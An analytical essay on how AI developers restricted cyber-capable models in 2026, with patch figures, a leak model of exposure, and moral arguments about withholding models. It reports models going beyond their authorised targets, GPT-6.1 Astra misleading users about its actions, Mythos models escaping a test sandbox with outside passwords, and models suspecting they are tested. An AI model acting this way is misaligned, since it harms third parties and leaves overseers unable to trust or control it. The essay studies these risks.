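On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. Partners would search their own systems and open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

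Anthropic described three finds in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

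Anthropic could discuss these flaws because the maintainers had already patched them. For many other flaws, it published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from the full description. The string doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company had written it by April. This partly solves the problem of proving that a model has a dangerous ability without helping attackers, though outsiders have to wait for the proof.

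Some outsiders found the claims credible because Google, which competes with Anthropic, had joined the project. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, however, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

### Thousands of flaws, few recorded repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Most partners' repairs are not public. Mozilla, an exception, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

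Anthropic reported that its model had found 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75, about one in seven.

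Anthropic expected many more patches, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But it admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger long after the 90 days had passed for the earliest reports. By 2 November the total had grown to 37,966 findings. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them individually and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

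Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has criticised the project since it began. His figures come from Anthropic's own records, which are incomplete. In September, Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. The ledger also seems to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products, since Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws by May than the ledger listed in November. So 217 is too low for the whole project. Even if the real number for open-source software is several times higher, maintainers have fixed only a small part of the reported flaws.

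Many of the reports were also less useful than the totals suggest. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026) describes what happened to 34 of them in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Nineteen were not security flaws, Stenberg confirmed six as real but minor, and nine were awaiting a decision.

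Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This moves checking, the slowest part of the work, from Anthropic to the volunteers.

Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that he could trace to Anthropic. He treats this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. The evidence is weak because a successful defensive project would produce the same result, with maintainers patching the flaws before attackers knew about them. The figure also doesn't show what attackers would have found with access to the model.

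Fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the open-source one, because companies can fix their own programs without coordinating with anyone. But it suggests that having engineers ready to fix flaws mattered more than having the best model. Exclusive access was therefore worth more to Mozilla than to a volunteer with a backlog.

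### The Discord group

Outsiders got past the restriction on the first day, 7 April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members of a private channel on Discord, a chat service, got into Mythos Preview by guessing its web address. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and the group also used information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks.

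Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its systems. As far as anyone has reported, the group never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the group had access to the model for about two weeks, long enough for people with worse intentions to use it to look for flaws. Bloomberg's information came at least partly from the group, so there is some reason to doubt the claim that it attacked nobody.

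Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access to Mythos Preview while CISA, the American government's cyber-defence agency, did not yet. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. A restriction that depends on contractors can let outsiders in while a major defender is still waiting for access.

### How soon did rivals catch up?

Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. The same Axios article reported that OpenAI was already finishing one and would offer it to a few companies through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

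In May the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. So within weeks a second company was selling a model that could sometimes carry out the whole attack. If Graham meant this kind of ability, even his shortest estimate was much too long.

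The results don't show how far apart the two models were. If nine successes fell at random among 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. The institute also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic had announced, so the gap in April may have been different. Glasswing's partners needed to find unknown flaws in large programs, which is a different task from attacking a simulated network. The test also didn't measure how much of a model's ability a customer could use despite the filters on the public product.

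OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, came closer on a broader measure. An unnamed source told Axios that it had "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI's customers were using it by early September, less than five months after Graham's forecast. This is only one person's description, but it again suggests a lead shorter than six months.

In June Anthropic made a different forecast, that *many* other companies would have such models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Two rich American companies reached this level within months of each other, but that doesn't show whether the forecast is right, and the forecast period only began in December.

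### Fable 5: selling the model without some of its uses

Anthropic soon ended the general restriction itself. On 2 June, it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the public with safeguards. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* had reported in late May that a release was due "in the coming weeks", so Anthropic was presumably close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote on 2 June that it did not yet have them.

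Nine weeks had passed since the announcement of Mythos Preview, compared with almost nine months for GPT-2. Anthropic now sells one model under two names instead of releasing smaller versions first, an arrangement it explains for a later pair in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to users Anthropic has approved for work in security or the life sciences.

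Fable's safeguards include classifiers that look for high-risk requests, such as writing an exploit. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers it. In version 5.2, released in November, Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers those about biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

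Releasing a model with filters lets the public use most of it, but the early filters also stopped much legitimate work, and customers complained. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene about 60% less often in some users' cybersecurity work and 85% less often in medical and biological questions. Fable 5.2 then cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60%. If both cuts applied to a user who met 100 such blocks with Fable 5, that user would meet about 16 with Fable 5.2.

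Anthropic says the safeguards in version 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If so, many of the earlier blocks did not protect anyone. The company was also trying to win customers before selling shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to relax the filters as well as a technical one.

### When the government steps in

Soon after the June release, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about 18 days because of a directive from the US Commerce Department. Defenders lost access along with the general public, since Mythos 5 was the version for approved users. Anthropic could comply only because it had not published the weights.

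The government also intervened before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

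Officials wanted to be sure the company had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' source. But Mint pointed out that American agencies collect flaws that others haven't discovered to use against adversaries, and that repairs under Glasswing could make many of those flaws useless. Government approval of the list of users therefore isn't a neutral check on whether a company has chosen the right defenders.

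### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra much as Anthropic had released Fable 5. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. It also warned customers that the safeguards might mistake ordinary work for misuse and slow or stop it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying subscribers would follow "over the coming days". The wait for the ordinary model was therefore very short, and the lasting restriction was on what people could do with it.

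OpenAI was also concerned about what Astra might do without anyone asking. After the Hugging Face attack, it designed a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI normally adds, did so in 48% of trials, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran the test itself, and called Astra its "most aligned model".

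Before the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the same kind of behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It sometimes carried on without checking with the user, even when using outside tools was risky, and sometimes misled people about what it had done.

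Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Users want a model that keeps working when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but a model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to work around a limit. If the two qualities are linked, an improvement that customers want can make a model less safe to release, and a perfect score for one version doesn't guarantee the same for the next.

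OpenAI kept the model after cancelling its public launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hoped to reuse its *base model*, the product of the long first stage of training, to build later GPT-6 models. The risks of theft and internal use therefore remained.

Customers waited seven weeks for a replacement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with extra filters for high-risk security requests, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reported that it was also OpenAI's first public model to reach "High" on the company's measure of how much a model could speed up AI research. If OpenAI built it on the shelved base, the company had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra for further training rather than abandoned it.

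### Different reasons need different remedies

| Model | What the developer held back | Main reason | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model, from all but approved organisations | Misuse by attackers; it was also costly to run | Never generally released; approved users now get newer Mythos models |
| Claude Fable 5 | High-risk uses in security and biology; for about 18 days, everything | Misuse, then a government directive | Returned after the suspension; Fable 5.2 has succeeded it |
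| GPT-5.6 | The model, at first, from all but government-approved partners | Government request | On sale by September; newer models have succeeded it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its strongest cyber abilities, from all but trusted testers | Misuse | Released in September; GPT-6.2 Astra has succeeded it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model | Its own conduct | Unreleased; OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model |

When the danger is misuse, a developer can check who its users are. *Trusted-access programmes* do this by asking people to apply, verifying their identity and work, and then loosening the filters for them. One of them, Glasswing, grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 by June. In October Anthropic replaced its closed list with three levels of access that any security team can apply for. In November it let business customers outside the programme use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product.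 On 30 November it opened the model to verified public-sector teams in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

Anthropic thought in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need abilities like these. Wider access partly addresses the complaint that a company chose who would benefit, but every new user and contractor gives people like the Discord group another possible way to get access.

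Checking users does little to prevent harm from a model that exceeds its instructions. A hospital with an honest security team can still be harmed if the model attacks the wrong network or hides what it has done. The developer has to change the model, contain it, or keep it from everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The companies have no common standard for when such conduct should stop a release. Anthropic later tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5, which it had given to approved users in June, used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but the 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect that they were being tested, and Anthropic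 acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real work harder to predict.

Cost is the hardest reason to separate from the others, because a company gains nothing by advertising it. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost partners $25 per million *tokens* (pieces of words) sent and $125 per million received, five times the price of Opus. Few ordinary customers would have paid that much, so Anthropic might have held the model back for a few months even if it had posed no danger. The economic reason to restrict such models weakened as the filters improved, with Fable 5.1 costing an estimated 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. But cost can't explain why Anthropic still checks who may use Mythos 5.2, since it sells the same model to everyone as Fable.

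## When does a delay reduce harm?

Anthropic is trying to give software makers time to repair their software by checking who may use its Mythos models. This helps only if they finish before attackers get a similar model from somebody else. In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya described the disagreement about whether such delays are useful. Sceptics think that if people want a technology enough, another group will release it anyway. Others answer that even a short delay can make a large difference if people use it to build defences, as they often do in computer security.

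### A small model with invented numbers

*Exposure* is the time during which attackers have a capability and the defences against it are not ready:

exposure = date defences are ready − date attackers gain the capability

If the defences are ready first, the exposure is zero.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in month 0 a laboratory could finish a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A rival will build a similar one by month 12, or by month 8 if an announcement spurs it on. Attackers get the capability five months after the rival succeeds, because by then somebody has published the weights of a comparable model. Defenders need nine months to prepare from the first public warning that such a model exists.

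| The laboratory's choice | First public warning | Defences ready | Rival succeeds | Attackers gain the capability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds the model | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 12 | Month 17 | 4 months |
| Publishes the weights at once | Month 0 | Month 9 | Makes no difference | Month 0 | 9 months |
| Announces the model and restricts access | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 8 | Month 13 | None |
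| Builds in secret, with no leak | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 12 | Month 17 | 4 months |

If the laboratory never builds the model, defenders hear nothing until the rival succeeds, so they finish four months too late. Because of the idea hazard, an announcement brings the rival's success forward by four months. But it also lets defenders start 12 months sooner, so they finish four months before attackers get anything.

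Without an announcement, defenders start only when the rival succeeds, so the exposure is four months (nine minus five) whether that happens in month 12 or month 30. An announcement also gives defenders the laboratory's full lead over its rival as time to work. Even if the news helped the rival succeed by month 4, defenders would finish just in time.

Building a model in secret gives the same four months as never building it, but creates weights that someone could steal. If a thief took them in month 0 and kept quiet, attackers could have 21 months before the defences were ready, though their attacks would probably alert people sooner.

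A restricted model can leak too. If *q* is the chance that it escapes at once, the average result is:

expected exposure = 9 × *q*

The average exposure from restricting access equals the four months from never building when *q* is 4/9, or about 44%. If the chance of a leak is lower than that, restricting access gives less exposure on average. A later leak does less damage, since weights that escaped in month 6 would leave only three months of exposure. But if attackers could do much more damage in a long period of exposure than in a short one, a laboratory might reasonably prefer a certain four months to a one-in-three chance of nine, even though the second option has the lower average.

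### When never building does better

The calculation so far assumes that a complete defence is possible. If no defence works, all that matters is when attackers get the capability. They get it in month 17 if the laboratory never builds the model and in month 13 if the laboratory announces it, so never building it delays attackers by four months.

Many defences prevent only some of the harm. The two choices lead to the same position from month 21, so only the earlier months matter. If the laboratory announces the model and restricts it, attackers have eight months before then and face the defence throughout, compared with four months and no defence if it never builds the model. Eight months at half the damage is as bad as four months at full damage, so with these numbers, and leaving leaks aside, announcing and restricting is better only if the defence would prevent more than half the harm.

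The result also changes if there is no rival. If every developer capable of building the model refrains, attackers never get the capability, and there are no weights to steal. One laboratory can't bring this about alone, because the first row of the table applies again if even one capable rival goes ahead.

A laboratory could also issue the warning without building the model. Fewer people might believe it, and defenders wouldn't have the model to help them find flaws. Suppose the defenders needed 18 months instead of nine. If the warning didn't speed up the rival, they would finish one month after attackers got the capability, which is still better than four months after.

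A warning is useless if people don't act on it. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. If defenders don't start work until attackers have the capability, they are exposed for nine months whatever the laboratory does, and an announcement only makes that period begin sooner.

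### How soon do attackers get the weights?

The five-month lag is the easiest of the invented numbers to replace with a measured one. Several groups measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models are a reasonable guide to what attackers have, since anyone can run them unobserved and remove their safeguards.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the leading closed models by an average of four months across many kinds of task. For each day of the year so far, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. Under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

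The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

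AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Overall, AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It warns that this estimate doesn't predict how quickly they will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

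Never building the model leaves five months of exposure if the lag is four months, and two months if the lag is seven. Announcing and restricting still leaves none in both cases, but the leak probability that would cancel its advantage falls from 56% to 22%. With a nine-month lag, which is within AISI's range for 2025, never building would also leave no exposure. A shrinking lag therefore strengthens the case for an early warning.

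These measurements don't fit the model exactly. Epoch and AISI count from the release of a closed model, which its developer may have finished weeks earlier. Epoch also leaves out models with too few public test results, so its figure mostly shows how soon open-weight models catch up with products on sale. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two.

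The lag also depends on the task. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, announced in August, specifically to find flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at writing exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but couldn't complete the hardest stages of writing an exploit.

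By November the gap looked smaller on at least one test. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated networks. A DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73% of the objectives, against 81% for an OpenAI model available only to approved users. In the harder of two scenarios, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker using DeepSeek's could make many more attempts for the same money.

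The laboratory's lead over its rival matters at least as much as the lag, and the invented figure for it is far too long for Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. If the two models were roughly equal, Anthropic gave defenders a head start of about half a month. With that lead and the other numbers unchanged, the exposure is 3.5 months with the announcement and four without it. A leak risk of about 9% would cancel the gain, so the sceptics are nearly right when a company is only weeks ahead.

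### How quickly do software repairs spread?

The nine months for defences are harder to check, because several people have to confirm the flaw, write a patch, release it and install it before a computer is safe. Project Glasswing reported flaws faster than volunteer maintainers could handle them, so the first two steps can take a long time.

Releasing a fix and installing it can both be quick. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied 18 fixes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. The median time between a fix appearing in the public source code and its release to users was 19 days. Windows Autopatch, which automatically updates organisations' computers, typically gets a patch to 90% of them within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Many other business systems take weeks or months. Industrial control systems and medical devices are among the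 slowest, because their owners may have to wait for scheduled maintenance or for the manufacturer.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws that attackers exploited after disclosure, 16 exploits took a month or more to appear. Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could produce its first exploit from a Firefox fix in under an hour. By late October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had also produced exploits from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, in a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Each fix can therefore create a short new period of exposure for anyone who hasn't installed it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some people update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

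Compared with these times, some delays are too short to help much. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access. That is shorter than the median wait for a finished Firefox fix to reach users. The safeguards may not have lasted long either. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn describes a group that publishes versions of Z.ai's models with the refusals removed.

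jyn argues that installing fixes is now the hard part. Engineers may need physical access to a machine, or have to update a system in stages to keep it running, and a patch for the newest software doesn't protect a power grid that runs a version from 2012. If so, governments would get more from a delay by paying hospitals and local authorities to install repairs than by paying for more scans.

In October 2026 a researcher with restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 69% of websites whose language outsiders can identify. He worked with PHP's maintainers on a patch. According to *php2shell*, an account of the case by the security company Hacktron, some systems stay unpatched for months or years. Yet by 26 October there was no convincing public evidence of mass attacks.

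Hacktron suggests two reasons: criminals find it hard to make money from much of what they could steal, and open-weight models may not yet be good enough. In a trial, the company gave several models a working exploit to adapt to a new target. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours, while GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours. Exposure measures attackers' opportunity, so the harm can be much smaller than a long exposure suggests.

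So many critical flaws were disclosed that month, including the PHP ones, that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the strain on emergency teams looked like "the system working", but expected the rise in disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had already noted a spike in disclosures after Claude Mythos.

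Mozilla is more hopeful, and predicts in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can now win "decisively". This is plausible for a browser with full-time security staff and automatic updates, but less so for a hospital. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. So publishing weights can speed up defence as well as attack, especially for organisations that AI companies haven't approved to use their restricted models.

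### Fraud, persuasion and biology

Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Banks can require staff to call customers back on a known number, and families can agree on a password, but each has to learn the new habit and keep to it. If such precautions prevented only a third of voice fraud, never building the AI model would do less harm than withholding it, by the calculation above. In the extra months after an announcement, attackers would do as much damage as in 5.3 months without any defence. If the laboratory had never built the AI model, the figure would be four months.

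Machine-written persuasion is also hard to defend against because honest people use the same tools. OpenAI's best detector for GPT-2 was too unreliable for websites to act on without other evidence. If readers trusted strangers less, they would also ignore honest ones.

AI models already have advanced abilities in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on some open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, and could increasingly help with laboratory work in real time. But defenders who are warned that a model could help someone make a pathogen still don't know which pathogen to expect, so they can't start on a specific vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines about 11 months later, and most of the world waited longer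 for doses.

Some precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving ventilation and stockpiling protective equipment, could begin after a general warning. They would reduce the harm from many pathogens but wouldn't stop every outbreak, and putting them in place widely could take years. Giving defenders time is therefore a weaker reason to build a model that is dangerous mainly in biology, and the developer would have to keep the weights secure for much longer.

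## Is keeping a dangerous model back morally like never having made it?

A developer that withholds a model able to help someone make a pathogen has to keep guarding the weights, which it would not have to do if it had never trained the model. Whether this difference matters morally affects what people can demand of a developer that has kept its model private and, so far, harmed nobody.

### If only outcomes count

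*Consequentialism* is the view that the results of an act make it right or wrong. If a laboratory trains a model and then erases it, and the outcomes and risks are the same as if the model had never been trained, a consequentialist has no reason to judge the two choices differently. Consequentialists also believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the results are equal.

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels defended that second claim with a pair of cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Most people think Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

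Warren Quinn replied that two acts can be equally bad even if one needs a stronger justification than the other. The police need less of a reason to enter your home than your neighbours do, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Similarly, a developer might need a better reason to create a danger than to leave alone one that somebody else created, even if people would blame it equally for doing either without a good reason.

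Frances Kamm suggests asking what we could demand of Smith and Jones afterwards. If killing one of them would somehow bring the child back, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. A milder version of her test works for laboratories. Suppose a dangerous model turns up on a criminal forum and repairing the damage will cost a billion dollars. Most people would ask the laboratory that trained the model to pay before asking one that had considered the same project and dropped it.

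A consequentialist can agree that the maker should pay, because charging it encourages other makers to be careful. She can also explain why the maker has a duty to guard the weights: it has them and understands them, so it is in the best position to protect people. By this reasoning, a company that bought the laboratory would have the same duty even though it hadn't trained the model, which seems right.

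Suppose a laboratory sells its only copy of a dangerous model and later learns that the buyer is careless. Although it no longer has the model, it still seems to have a stronger duty to warn the possible victims than a stranger who heard the same news. If so, some duties come from making the model rather than possessing it. A consequentialist could defend such duties only as a useful rule.

### Doing harm, enabling it and allowing it

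Many philosophers who reject consequentialism think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. You may not break a stranger's arm to save two other people's arms, but it seems more acceptable to let the stranger's arm break while you save the other two. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland's *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* argues for a third category, *enabling*. If John pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Tom at the bottom, John does harm. If the cart is already rolling and John doesn't bother to put a rock in its way, he allows harm. If a rock would have stopped the cart and John takes the rock away, philosophers disagree about what to call it, and the paper calls it enabling.

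On their account, someone who does harm performs an action that starts a complete causal process ending in the injury. Someone who enables harm also performs a relevant action, but no complete process links it to the injury. Someone who allows harm fails to act. Here is one way to apply these distinctions to AI developers.

| What happens | What the developer did | What comes between that and the harm | Category |
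|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into another company | Trained and ran the agent | Only the agent's own steps | Doing, if the agent counts as the developer's tool |
| A criminal uses published weights | Published them | The criminal's decision | Enabling |
| A thief copies guarded weights and uses them | Trained the model | The theft and the thief's decision | Enabling, less directly |
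| A rival's model causes harm | Never built one | Everything | Allowing at most |

Treating a criminal's choice as a gap in the causal process goes beyond the original examples, because carts don't make decisions. The case of the agent under test is also debatable. Quinn imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought the passenger kills that person, because the train's motion serves his purpose. An AI agent working on a company's task is similar in some ways. But Fiona Woollard argues that the answer for people who design and use machines depends partly on conventions that society hasn't settled yet.

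The possibility of theft separates withholding a model from never building it. A developer that withholds a model may still enable harm if someone steals it, which can't happen if the model doesn't exist. How serious this is depends on how bad it is to enable harm. Philippa Foot counted enabling harm as a kind of allowing it. Barry and colleagues found that, when assigning responsibility for compensation, people treated enabling more like doing harm if the enabler was at fault, and more like allowing harm if the enabler was innocent.

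By that standard, a developer that left its weights on a badly protected server would owe the victims nearly as much as if it had attacked them, while one that took every reasonable precaution would owe much less. The experiments only measure what people believe about compensation, and people could be mistaken, but the result is plausible. If it is right, how bad it is morally to build a model and withhold it depends heavily on how well the developer secures it.

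### What a maker owes

Suppose the developer gets tired of paying for security and dismisses the staff who guard the weights, and the weights are then stolen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Jeff McMahan has proposed that removing a protection counts as merely allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it and it needs their continued effort. By this rule, the developer would only be allowing the theft.

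That seems far too lenient, because the developer is protecting people from something it made. In McMahan's examples, the danger comes from somewhere else, such as a fire or poverty, and the person offering protection is doing others a favour.

A case called *Poisoner* is a closer comparison. In the morning, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot that one man drinks from every afternoon. The philosopher Nathan Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, although people should normally save five rather than one. But she may not drive over an unconscious bystander to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Her duty to remove the danger she created is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue, but weaker than the duty not to kill.

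A developer that discovers a theft should therefore warn the likely targets first, even if its staff could help more people by working on something else. It should not damage a hospital's computers to delete a copy that the thief has hidden there. Unlike the poisoner, the developer didn't mean to hurt anyone. Charlotte Unruh points out that the same problem arises when people decide what to do about climate harm from their past emissions. Most of them didn't intend the harm either, but it would be odd to say that they are in the same position as people who had emitted nothing.

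Ingmar Persson objects that there is "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring especially about one's own violations of people's rights. His objection would apply to a developer that spent its whole safety budget guarding a mildly dangerous model while ignoring a much worse one that a rival had published. It is less convincing as an argument that makers have no special duties. The maker usually knows the most about its model, so giving it the first responsibility rarely means neglecting anyone else.

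The maker has to guard the weights from its own staff and contractors as well as from outsiders. It also has to monitor what the model does, since models under test have already attacked other companies, and warn people whom a theft or an escape could hurt. If it can no longer afford to do these things, or doesn't know how, it should destroy the weights.

A laboratory that has erased its model is in nearly the same position as one that never trained it, except that its staff would still know how to make another. A developer that plans to withhold its model should ask before training whether it will be able to pay for security in ten years.

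### Designs that outlast their makers

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946. Sixty years later he told *The Times* that it distressed him to see his guns kill peaceful people, and that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented the rifle to protect his country. Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), argues that this shouldn't comfort him much. Weapons research produces a design, which anyone with the right materials and skills can still use after the original rifles have rusted. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult from the siege of Syracuse in 212 BCE. A designer may be right about the war she is working for, but she can't control who uses her design in later wars.

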